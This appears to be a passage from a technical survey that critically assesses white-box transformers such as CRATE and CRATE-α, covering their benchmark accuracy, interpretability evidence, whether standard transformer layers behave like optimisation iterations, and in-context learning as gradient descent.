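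## How well the derived networks perform and how readable they are

A white-box transformer could be worth using even if its layers don't lower the objective it was derived from. It might predict well, or people might find it easier to understand than a standard transformer.

### Image classification in 2023

Yu and colleagues trained CRATE in four sizes on ImageNet-1K, the version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, and compared it with two small ViTs:

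| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1M | 66.7% |
| CRATE-Small | 13.1M | 69.2% |
| CRATE-Base | 22.8M | 70.8% |
| CRATE-Large | 77.6M | 71.3% |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7M | 71.5% |
| ViT-Small | 22.1M | 72.4% |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE was 1.6 points behind, which Yu and colleagues call similar performance. The rest of the table is less kind. More than tripling the parameters from Base to Large gained half a point, and ViT-Tiny beat CRATE-Large with about a fourteenth of its parameters. (Yu and colleagues do say that their goal was not to compete with heavily engineered transformers.)

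CRATE-Base also uses roughly 40% more multiplications per image than ViT-Small, although the two have about the same number of parameters. Its tokens are twice as wide, and each layer multiplies by its dictionary twice, once as $D$ and once as $D^\top$.

After fine-tuning on four smaller data sets, CRATE-Base came within half a point of ViT-Small on three and was 3.3 points behind on the fourth, a set of cat and dog breeds. The gap was wider with DINO, which trains a network without labels by making it match a slowly changing copy of itself on different crops of an image. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 67.4% for CRATE-Base and 75.6% for ViT-Small.

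More data helped both designs. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* reports that after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, CRATE-Base reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1K and a ViT-Base of the same depth and width reached 85.8%. ViT-Base has far more parameters because its weights aren't tied.

### CRATE-α

*Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* attributes CRATE's poor scaling to the ISTA step and changes that step in three ways. In the table below, each row after the first adds one change to the previous row. All four networks are Base-sized, were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and split images into patches 32 pixels wide.

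| Second half of the layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ISTA step | 68.5% |
| Dictionary with four times as many columns | 73.8% |
| Separate dictionary for the output | 75.8% |
| Skip connection around the whole step | 76.5% |

With all three changes, the second half of a layer takes two ISTA iterations, starting from a code of zero, and adds the result to its input:

$$A_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\eta D^\top Y - \eta\lambda\big), \qquad A_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_1 - \eta D^\top(DA_1 - Y) - \eta\lambda\big),$$

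$$Z^{l+1} = Y + \hat D A_2.$$

The wider dictionary makes the step a better form of sparse coding. With $4d$ columns in $d$ dimensions, a token has many exact codes rather than one, so the penalty can favour the sparser ones. But the step now makes the internal code $A_2$ sparse, and the layer multiplies that code by a dictionary before passing it on. The tokens themselves therefore need not be sparse, even though the sparse rate reduction objective rewards sparse tokens.

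The separate output dictionary $\hat D$ takes the layer further from the derivation. The LASSO constrained the earlier output, $DA_2$, to approximately reconstruct $Y$, but it does not constrain $\hat D A_2$. If the step stopped after one iteration, it would add $\hat D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\eta D^\top Y - \eta\lambda)$, which is an ordinary feed-forward part with the same fixed bias for every hidden unit, so the second iteration is the only part of the algorithm that remains.

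With the skip connection, the layer again has the overall shape of a standard block. The paper explains the layer intuitively as finding sparse patterns in the tokens and using them to refine the tokens gradually, and it claims that the changes preserve mathematical interpretability. That claim is hard to accept for the original objective, sparse rate reduction, because no optimization step on it has this form and no ReLU now removes the tokens' negative entries.

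The new design does scale much better. Smaller patches give the network more tokens to work with, from 49 per image at a width of 32 pixels to 784 at a width of 8:

| Patch width in pixels | CRATE-α-Base (about 72M) | CRATE-α-Large (about 254M) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| 16 for Base, 14 for Large | 81.2% | 83.9% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 85.1% |

The paper contrasts the gains from Base to Large with the original CRATE's half-point gain. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the original networks were trained only on ImageNet-1K, and larger models usually need more data to show their advantage.

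The saving in parameters is now much smaller. CRATE-α-Base has 72.3 million parameters, compared with 86.5 million for the corresponding ViT. With 16-pixel patches, it needs 25.8 billion operations per image, compared with 17.6 billion for the ViT, and most of the extra work comes from the second ISTA iteration. The closest comparison at equal computation is between the Large models on higher-resolution images. CRATE-α reached 84.6% accuracy with 210 billion operations per image and ViT reached 85.2% with 191 billion, at almost exactly the same processing speed.

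The largest CRATE-α, Huge, has 526.8 million parameters, somewhat fewer than the 655 million of the largest Token Statistics Transformer for text. It was trained to match images to captions using a frozen, pretrained text encoder, and processed about 3 billion training samples in total. It then classified 72.3% of ImageNet images correctly without training on ImageNet's labels, 2.5 points more than the Large version. A standard ViT-Huge did better, although its training settings differed. Standard vision transformers had by then reached 22 billion parameters, so these results do not test CRATE-α at the largest scales.

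### Language models

On text the gap is larger. Yu and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter CRATE to predict the next token, and *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* later added two versions of CRATE-α. The losses are for OpenWebText, in nats per token:

| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 124M | 2.85 |
| GPT-2 Small | 64M | 3.04 |
| CRATE | 60M | 3.37 |
| CRATE-α-Small | 57M | 3.28 |
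| CRATE-α-Base | 120M | 3.14 |

CRATE's loss was 0.33 nats higher than that of the GPT-2 of similar size, which means it gives the correct next token about 28% less probability (as a geometric mean). Its loss was also higher than the smaller GPT-2's on all three other data sets tested. The CRATE-α runs had completed only 80% and 55% of the planned training steps, and finishing them would probably have lowered their losses somewhat. Even so, CRATE-α-Base had a higher loss than a GPT-2 with about half its parameters.

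Yu and colleagues also trained a CRATE in the style of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it averaged 74.4 with 61 million parameters. BERT-Medium averaged 77.5 with 41 million, and BERT-Base 82.0 with 110 million. The WNLI test distorts this comparison. Its questions have two possible answers, and BERT-Medium scored 30.1%, well below guessing, while CRATE scored 56.3%. Without WNLI, CRATE trails BERT-Medium by almost 7 points instead of about 3.

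Yu and colleagues describe both sets of results as competitive, which seems generous.

### Accuracy as evidence for the theory

Even if CRATE had matched standard transformers everywhere, this wouldn't show that compression explains its success. A network's accuracy depends on its formula and weights, so someone who had found the CRATE layer by trial and error would have got the same 70.8% accuracy. No experiment can therefore compare the architecture with and without its derivation.

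The theory can, however, predict which changes to the layer should help. If the network works because it lowers the objective, a layer should usually perform better the closer it is to the derivation. The results are mostly the opposite. Restoring the derived output matrix lowered CRATE-Base's score by 7.5 points. In the CIFAR experiments of Hu and colleagues, correcting the sign of the attention step did help, but the two best networks departed from the derivation. The Token Statistics Transformer did better with an ordinary feed-forward part than with the ISTA step, and CRATE-α improved each time it was changed to be more like a standard block. The attention-only language model of Wang and colleagues also did much better without tied weights.

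The strongest result for the theory is the wider dictionary, which accounts for 5.3 points of CRATE-α's 8-point gain. Overcomplete dictionaries are well established in sparse coding, and someone working from the derivation would naturally try one. But the change also quadrupled the dictionary's size and added a second iteration. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* doesn't report a comparison with a plain feed-forward layer of the same size that uses one matrix for both input and output, so the gain may simply reflect a bigger layer.

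None of this refutes the theory either. An objective can be right even if a crude, one-step approximation to optimising it works badly, and Yu and colleagues could reasonably say that this is what happened. But if they do, the accuracy figures can't be used as evidence for the theory.

### Segmentation in the attention maps

The most striking evidence for readability comes from attention maps, which are heat maps of how much weight the class token gives each image patch in a single head of a vision transformer. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* shows maps from CRATE in which the bright patches trace the outline of an animal or a vehicle, although the network was trained only to classify images and was given no outlines. Ordinary ViTs were known to produce such maps after DINO training, but not after training on labels.

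The paper measures this in two ways, neither of which involves further training. One turns each map into a mask by keeping the 60% of patches with the most attention. It compares the mask with the true outline by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, and uses the best head for each type of object. The other, MaskCut, groups patches with similar features into candidate objects. Its score is average precision on a scale from 0 to 100. All the networks below are Base-sized with 8-pixel patches:

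| Network | Training | Mask overlap | MaskCut detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Labels | 23.6% | 1.3 |
| ViT | Labels | 19.2% | 0.4 |
| ViT | DINO | 27.3% | 2.5 |

At the Small size, CRATE's lead over the ViT trained on labels was larger, 23.9% against 14.1%.

The overlap scores look low partly because of the method. If an object fills a fifth of the image, a mask that covers 60% of the image can't score above 33%, and a random mask of that size would score about 18%. A few points of overlap are therefore a substantial difference. However, the method uses the true outlines to pick the best head, so the scores show that some head follows the object, but a user still wouldn't know which one to look at. The MaskCut scores are very low for every network, including those trained with DINO.

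To find out which part of the design matters, the same paper swapped the two halves of the layer separately, using Small networks:

| Attention | Second half | Mask overlap | MaskCut detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSSA | ISTA | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| MSSA | Feed-forward | 22.0% | 0.2 |
| Standard | ISTA | 18.4% | 0.0 |
| Standard | Feed-forward | 14.1% | 0.0 |

This is a good experiment, and it comes close to testing tied weights alone. Because MSSA's output matrix is free in practice, the network in the second row is nearly a standard transformer with tied weights, and it achieves most of the improvement in overlap. MaskCut, however, seems to benefit from both halves.

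The paper takes the result as support for the white-box design, but tied weights could produce readable maps for a simpler reason. In a standard head, the class token's attention can depend on one feature while the token collects another, so the patches it attends to need not resemble each other or the information it collects. With tied weights, a patch gets a high score only if its component in the head's subspace points the same way as the class token's, and that component is also what the head collects. A head that collects evidence for "dog" therefore has to attend to patches that resemble "dog" in its subspace. This explanation doesn't require any layer to lower a coding rate, and it would apply equally if the tied weights were derived from another objective or chosen without one.

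CRATE-α fits this reading fairly well. It keeps the tied weights but greatly changes the original sparsity step, and its MaskCut detection scores, 1.5 for Base and 2.0 for Large, are higher than CRATE's.

Individual heads also seem to specialise. The researchers picked four heads of one network by eye, using a picture of a horse, and found that the same heads highlighted legs, bodies, faces and ears in pictures of other animals. They give examples but don't measure how often this holds, and the remaining heads may be much harder to label.

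### Neurons in white-box language models

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) asked whether CRATE's individual neurons are easier to explain than GPT-2's. They trained both designs on the same text, with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers. Their version of CRATE has a dictionary with $4d$ columns and passes on the reconstruction $DA_2$. It lacks CRATE-α's separate output dictionary and extra skip connection. A neuron here means one entry of the sparse code in CRATE and one hidden unit of the feed-forward part in GPT-2.

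Their scoring method comes from OpenAI, with a variant from Anthropic. A language model reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short explanation, such as "phrases about gene expression". A second language model gets only this explanation and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

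Bai and Ma used three versions of the test. One mixes excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones, another uses only random excerpts, and Anthropic's version uses excerpts of just eight tokens. Each cell gives the average for CRATE and then for GPT-2:

| Layers | Top and random | Random only | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
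| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

The headline improvement of "up to 103%" comes from the random-only scores with six layers, where the correlation rises from about 0.03 to 0.06. With three layers, the same calculation gives more than 500%, which shows that percentage improvements mean little when the baseline is near zero. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in a neuron's activity. Some neurons score far higher, but the typical neuron in either design remains close to unexplained.

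CRATE has the higher average score in every comparison with two or more layers, and in most of them its scores vary less from layer to layer. But GPT-2 scores clearly higher with one layer, and two of the three comparisons with 12 layers are almost tied. The third, the random-only test, still shows a large relative gap, but it may be biased. For the 12-layer GPT-2, Bai and Ma left out neurons that never activated on the sampled text, because a correlation is undefined for them. The test samples only five random excerpts of 64 tokens, so a neuron that responds to one rare topic would usually be inactive. GPT-2's average may therefore exclude some of its most specific neurons.

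CRATE's neurons are also active more often than GPT-2's, which is odd for a design whose purpose is sparsity. Bai and Ma reply that GPT-2's hidden units only supply a correction to the tokens, whereas CRATE's code is the whole representation. This is a fair point, since everything a layer of their CRATE passes on has to go through the code. But it suggests another explanation for CRATE's higher scores. Its neurons must also encode basic facts, such as which word a token is, and a neuron that responds to a particular word is easy to describe.

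CRATE predicts text less well than GPT-2, so its neurons might be simpler only because the network is worse. The researchers ran two useful checks. First, the 12-layer CRATE scored higher on interpretability at the end of training than halfway through, when its loss was higher, which counts against this explanation. Second, a CRATE with 81.2 million parameters scored higher on all three interpretability tests than a GPT-2 with 81.1 million. However, they didn't compare CRATE with a GPT-2 stopped early at the same loss, a GPT-2 with tied attention weights, or one without the skip connection around its feed-forward part, so the source of the difference remains unclear.

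Another experiment used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained after the main model to express its activity as a sparse combination of learned features. If CRATE's neurons already corresponded to clean concepts, an autoencoder should improve on them only slightly. On the short-excerpt test, autoencoders raised CRATE's scores by about 5.8 points per layer and GPT-2's by about 6.4, so CRATE had nearly as much room for improvement as GPT-2. On the test with top and random excerpts, the autoencoder lowered CRATE's scores, which fits Bai and Ma's view better.

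They add that people can steer CRATE "without loss" by switching its neurons on directly, while steering through an autoencoder introduces reconstruction errors. GPT-2's own neurons have the same advantage over autoencoders.

### What "fully interpretable" could mean

Yu and colleagues call their networks "mathematically fully interpretable", but they explain "white-box" more narrowly, to mean that each layer's motivation and structure are well understood because the layer approximately improves some objective.

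Knowing an operator's role is different from knowing what its learned weights represent. For example, the mathematics of principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, is completely understood. But someone who applies it to a survey still has to study the answers to find out whether the third component reflects income, age or something that has no name.

Suppose CRATE mistakes a husky for a wolf. Its derivation describes a head as averaging the tokens' components in a learned subspace, but we can't tell from the derivation whether that subspace represents fur, ears or snow in the background. Researchers found the "leg" and "ear" heads by looking at pictures, and Bai and Ma needed two other language models to describe neurons. People use the same methods on standard transformers.

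The weights of a head can have only limited meaning, because the individual coordinates within its subspace are arbitrary, although the subspace as a whole may represent something. Replacing $U_k$ with $U_kQ$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, rotates these coordinates but leaves all the inner products and the head's output unchanged. (If the output matrix is free, it can absorb the rotation.) In the sparse code, however, the ReLU acts on each entry separately, so there is more reason to think that individual neurons have meanings of their own.

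The derivation gives each operator a purpose, but the attention step can raise the quantity it is supposed to lower, so even the operators' roles are not fully understood. "Fully interpretable" is therefore too strong for the operators, and it doesn't describe the learned content at all. Tied weights make inspection easier because each head has only one subspace to examine.

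## Do the layers of standard transformers act like iterations?

Nobody derived GPT-2 or Llama from an objective over the token matrix, but their layers might still behave like the steps of an algorithm. According to the iterative-inference hypothesis, each layer of a trained network slightly improves a running estimate of the answer, instead of computing something new for later layers to build on. The hypothesis doesn't require the layers to lower any particular function, so it can be true even if claim (b) is false for every objective covered so far.

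### Updates and the loss gradient

The idea comes from residual networks for images. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who argued in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* that training pushes each block towards lowering the loss, started from an expansion. If block $l$ adds $F_l(Z^l)$, and $\mathcal L(Z)$ is the loss when the final classifier reads $Z$ directly, then for $L$ blocks with small additions

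$$\mathcal L(Z^{L+1}) \approx \mathcal L(Z^1) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\langle F_l(Z^l),\, \nabla\mathcal L(Z^l)\big\rangle.$$

The average cosine between update and gradient on CIFAR-10 was negative for every block, especially the later ones, as their argument predicts. The early blocks of some networks changed the representation drastically. Later blocks made small corrections, which mainly helped the network classify images it was already close to classifying correctly.

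A real iteration should also work when run for more steps than usual. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 more times, after scaling down its output to stop the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 of these images, so the gain was about five images. The loss fell on the training set but rose on the test set.

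Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, repeated the cosine measurement on Pythia 6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. In every layer, the update pointed against the loss gradient at least 95% of the time. An exact gradient step would have a cosine of −1, but no measured cosine was larger than 0.05 in size, so the updates were at least 87 degrees away from steepest descent. Random directions in a space with 8.4 million dimensions would typically give cosines of about 0.0003, so the alignment is real, but at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient.

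This comparison is a little biased against the hypothesis. The gradient of the loss depends on the actual next token, which the model doesn't have, so even an ideal layer could only follow an average over likely continuations. (CRATE's objective avoids this problem because it depends only on the tokens and the weights.) On the other hand, some negative alignment is almost guaranteed. If the updates are small and the network predicts well, the inner products have to add up to the total drop in loss, whatever the individual layers do.

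### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A language model produces its prediction by normalising the final token vector and multiplying it by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same two operations to the vector from an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions approach the final one fairly steadily. The method fails in some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction was often the input token.

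Their tuned lens first translates the vector $z^l$ of layer $l$ into the format of the final layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(z^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l z^l + b_l).$$

The lens's parameters, $A_l$ and $b_l$, are trained to reproduce the model's own final prediction. Training on the correct token instead would reward the lens for learning information that the model hasn't learned. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the decoded predictions tended to converge smoothly to the final output, with a lower error at each successive layer.

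Gradient steps on one function would produce smooth convergence, but so would many other processes. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The distance to the final state is 5.7 at the start, 4 halfway through and 1 before the last layer. It falls at every step, even though the layers are unrelated and share no objective. A lens trained to predict the final output would probably show steady progress here too.

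The intermediate predictions also look less like refinements of a single estimate. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of those early guesses. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", but "refine" is a loose word for changing that many guesses.

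Gupta and colleagues also found two phases in multiple-choice questions. The early layers move the valid options (A, B, C and D) to the top of the ranking, and the later layers choose between them. To test this without a lens, they took the activation from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. One function could in principle govern both phases, but the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a change of task halfway through.

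The estimate also does not always improve from layer to layer. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's". In every model, the logit lens showed family words with high probability about two thirds of the way through the layers. In almost all of them, the final layers then spread the probability out again. Phi-4-Reasoning was an extreme case. Its accuracy on the longest stories reached up to 50% in intermediate layers and dropped to 10% at the end, perhaps partly because the prompts did not use the format the model was trained on. The final layers may be correcting overconfidence, which would lower the average loss while making some correct answers less likely. RoBERTa also did not progress gradually, as its loss stayed high until its last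 few layers.

### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

If every layer took the same gradient step on the same function, the layers would be interchangeable. Several groups have tested this by rearranging the layers of trained models. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbours in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes experiments that ran some of Qwen3-8B's layers twice.

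| Change | Expected from identical gradient steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one layer | Slightly worse | Small loss for middle layers, catastrophic for the first |
| Swap two neighbours | No change | Less harmful than a deletion |
| Reverse the middle layers | No change | Gradual decline, steepest for mathematics and abstract reasoning |
| Replace the middle layers with copies of the central one | No change | Rapid fall to guessing, worse than removing them |
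| Run layers 18–22 twice | Slightly better | Higher accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning |

Across their deletions and swaps, Lad and colleagues report that the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy without any retraining. People often cite this robustness as evidence for iterative inference, but small updates are enough to explain much of it. If one layer adds $u(z)$ and the next adds $v(z)$, then swapping them changes the result by approximately

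$$v'(z)\,u(z) - u'(z)\,v(z),$$

where $u'$ and $v'$ are the Jacobians. Both terms are products of two small quantities. If each layer changes the state by about a tenth, and its update is about as sensitive to the state, the order matters by only about a hundredth. This holds whether or not $u$ and $v$ are gradients, and whether or not they serve the same purpose.

The copying experiment is harder to reconcile with a shared step. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did more damage than skipping them, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. A defender of the shared step could reply that the central layer's step is too long to repeat so many times, but even then the layers are clearly not interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares the swap and copying tests in Qwen3-8B and finds that they disagree about which layers are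 redundant, since two layers can work in either order without doing the same job. Removing layers chosen by the copying test did several times more damage than removing layers chosen by the swap test.

The best evidence that layers act like iterations comes from repeating them. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) also reports that repeating a block of four middle layers, without further training, improved performance on simple reasoning tasks. Repetition seems to work well for a group of different layers, not for a single layer. However, the Qwen3-8B result came from a sweep over every possible block, so part of the gain may come from selecting the block that scored best.

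*From Growing to Looping* also tested models trained to run the same layers several times, which are iterative by construction. These looped models tolerated swaps less well than ordinary models did, so tolerance of swaps is a poor sign of iteration.

### Refinement or new computation

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deep models use their later layers to combine earlier results or merely to adjust the prediction. In their main experiments, they ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The size of each layer's update relative to the current state dropped sharply around the middle of the network. Updates in much of the first half tended to erase what was already in the state, while those in the second half tended to strengthen it.

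They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added and almost none on how the model processed later tokens, but it still affected the current prediction. The logit lens showed predictions approaching the final one from about the midpoint. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines next-token probabilities.

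An iterative algorithm might need more steps for harder problems. "Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?" did not find that models used more layers for questions that required more reasoning steps, or for harder competition problems, in tests with 20 examples per level. It also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. We would expect this if the larger model were a finer discretisation of the same process, but also if both models went through the same sequence of quite different stages.

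*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The fraction of the network that comes before the switch to refinement stayed roughly constant across model sizes and task difficulty, and training for long written reasoning did not increase it. But the fraction depends heavily on the measure, as the paper acknowledges. For the 32B base model on GSM8K, the switch came 73% of the way through according to the direction of the updates, and 91% or 94% according to two versions of the logit lens. For one small model, a version of the lens placed the switch at layer 1.

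Curth and colleagues found partly conflicting evidence on whether models use more layers for harder problems. They tested models on stories that required 2 to 10 steps of reasoning. Every answer was a single token, which avoids averaging over the easy words in a longer answer. In some of the larger models, the correct relation began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones, but most smaller models showed little difference. After fine-tuning on the task, GPT-2 and Pythia models adapted their use of depth to difficulty more clearly, especially when the training wasn't designed to preserve their general language ability. So the architecture doesn't seem to impose a fixed schedule.

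*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that late layers are also weak in protein language models, although the pattern is less clear in ESM3.

Weak late layers may act as an ensemble rather than as steps of an iteration. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways of using depth. Layers could build increasingly abstract features, follow a smooth path in small steps, or each make a similar contribution with its own error, so that the errors partly cancel. Small gradient steps on one smooth function would be the second type, and successive updates would usually point in similar directions.

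In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned the token vectors by almost 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers made small turns of similar size. In deeper models these turns were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, which fits both smooth steps and averaging. But neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth path. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also fitted a formula to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found that the part of the loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to depth raised to the power $1.2 \pm 0.3$. Averaging independent errors would give an exponent of 1, but a smooth process can too, so they compared the two in small artificial networks and concluded that most layers of language models behave like an ensemble. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In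 Attention* (2026) attributes this behaviour to the nonlinearity of attention.

Even an ensemble can be written as gradient descent. If layer $k$ contributes an estimate $x_k$, the running average is

$$m_k = m_{k-1} - \frac1k\,(m_{k-1} - x_k),$$

which is a gradient step of size $1/k$ on $\tfrac12(m - x_k)^2$. Each layer has its own function, though, and nothing guarantees that any one of them falls throughout. The description "each layer takes a gradient step" is too flexible to test unless someone specifies the function in advance.

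### Are trained attention weights symmetric?

Most of the energy derivations do specify a function, and they require symmetric attention weights. This can be checked in any open model. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, combine the query and key matrices of a layer into one matrix $M$, which determines the attention scores before the softmax. They split it into a symmetric part $M_s = \tfrac12(M + M^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $M_a = \tfrac12(M - M^\top)$ and compare their sizes:

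$$s = \frac{\lVert M_s\rVert_F^2 - \lVert M_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}.$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which doesn't fit its stated range of −1 to 1, so the scores below may be double their correct values. Encoders such as BERT fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama are causal, meaning each token can use only earlier ones.

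| Model | Type | Heads share keys | Median symmetry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Encoder | No | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | No | 0.47 |
| ModernBERT-base | Encoder | No | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 | Decoder | No | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | Decoder | No | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B | Decoder | Yes | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | Decoder | Yes | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Decoder | Yes | 0.00 |

Saponati and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Every time token $j$ helps predict token $i$, gradient descent adds a multiple of $z_i z_j^\top$ to $M$. In an encoder, token $i$ also helps predict token $j$, which adds a multiple of the transpose, and the sum of the two is approximately symmetric. In a decoder, only the earlier token can help predict the later one, so the transposed term is missing. This explanation doesn't involve an energy function, so BERT's partial symmetry is not evidence that BERT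 lowers one.

The scores closest to zero belong to models in which several query heads share one key matrix. The same contrast appears within the Llama 2 family, where only the 70B model in the table shares keys. Causal training may therefore account for the drop from about 0.5 to about 0.15, and the rest may come from shared keys or from how the calculation handles them.

Starting with symmetry can speed up training even if training then reduces it. When Saponati and colleagues initialized 12-layer encoders with equal query and key matrices, the models reached the usual final loss in 20% fewer epochs on Wikipedia and 35% fewer on another web data set, but there was no gain on a third. Symmetry decreased during training but remained higher than in models initialized at random.

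For causal language models, the result rules out an exact match with the energies that need symmetric weights. The tied matrices of CRATE and of Yang and colleagues would score 1. The Energy Transformer allows asymmetric weights, but it needs the extra key part that standard attention lacks. The causal mask is also an obstacle, as it was for the text version of the Token Statistics Transformer. A causal attention layer that moves information between tokens fails the symmetric-Jacobian test even with symmetric weights, though it could still lower some function.

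### No single subspace per head

CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, isn't properly defined for Llama, because a standard head's independent query, key, value and output matrices can each pick out a different subspace for $R^c$. Computing the objective layer by layer therefore can't settle whether Llama's layers act like iterations that optimize it.

The choice of subspace can reverse the answer. Suppose a head's keys depend only on the first coordinate and its values only on the second, and a layer moves two identical tokens from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. With $\gamma = 1$, $R^c$ falls from 0.55 to 0 in the key subspace and rises from 0 to 0.55 in the value subspace. The sparsity term, which counts nonzero entries, is almost the same at every layer, because a standard block ends with an addition instead of a ReLU and so leaves hardly any entry of the token matrix exactly zero.

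## Do transformers run gradient descent on examples in the prompt?

A language model often does a task better when the prompt includes a few examples of it, even though the model's weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning, and one popular explanation is that the forward pass runs gradient descent on the examples.

The claim is that a transformer's layers run gradient descent on a small implicit model, such as the slope of a line, to lower its prediction loss on the examples in the prompt. The network doesn't store this model as weights, so it shows up only in how the layers change the tokens. CRATE's layers are instead meant to lower a coding-rate objective by updating the token matrix itself.

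### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples, each with an input vector $x_i$ and a target number $y_i$, followed by a new input $x$ without a target. Linear regression looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ from $w = 0$ gives

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad w^\top x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

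The prediction is a sum of the examples' targets, each weighted by the inner product of that example's input with the new input. This has the form of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make a linear attention layer do exactly this. Each example is one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the test token is $(x, 0)$. The query and key matrices keep the input and discard the target. The value matrix keeps the target and reverses its sign, and the output matrix multiplies by $\eta/N$. The layer then changes the last entry of every token $j$ by the same rule:

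$$y_j \;\to\; y_j - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i^\top x_j) \;=\; y_j - w^\top x_j.$$

The step replaces each example's target with the remaining error. The test token then holds the negative of the prediction, and the readout reverses the sign.

For example, suppose the prompt contains the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, which lie on the line $y = 2x$, and a test input of 3. With $\eta = 0.2$, the factor $\eta/N$ is 0.1. Gradient descent moves $w$ from 0 to $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$ and predicts 3. In the attention layer, the test token's scores are 3 and 6 and the values are −2 and −4, so the layer adds $0.1 \times (-6 - 24) = -3$. The three tokens become $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(3, -3)$.

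Because the targets now hold the remaining errors, a second identical layer takes the next gradient step. It brings $w$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, provided the test token isn't used as a key or value. The sum of the squared example targets falls from 20 to 5 after the first layer and to 1.25 after the second. The construction therefore lowers a function of the token matrix, but that function is the prediction loss in another form.

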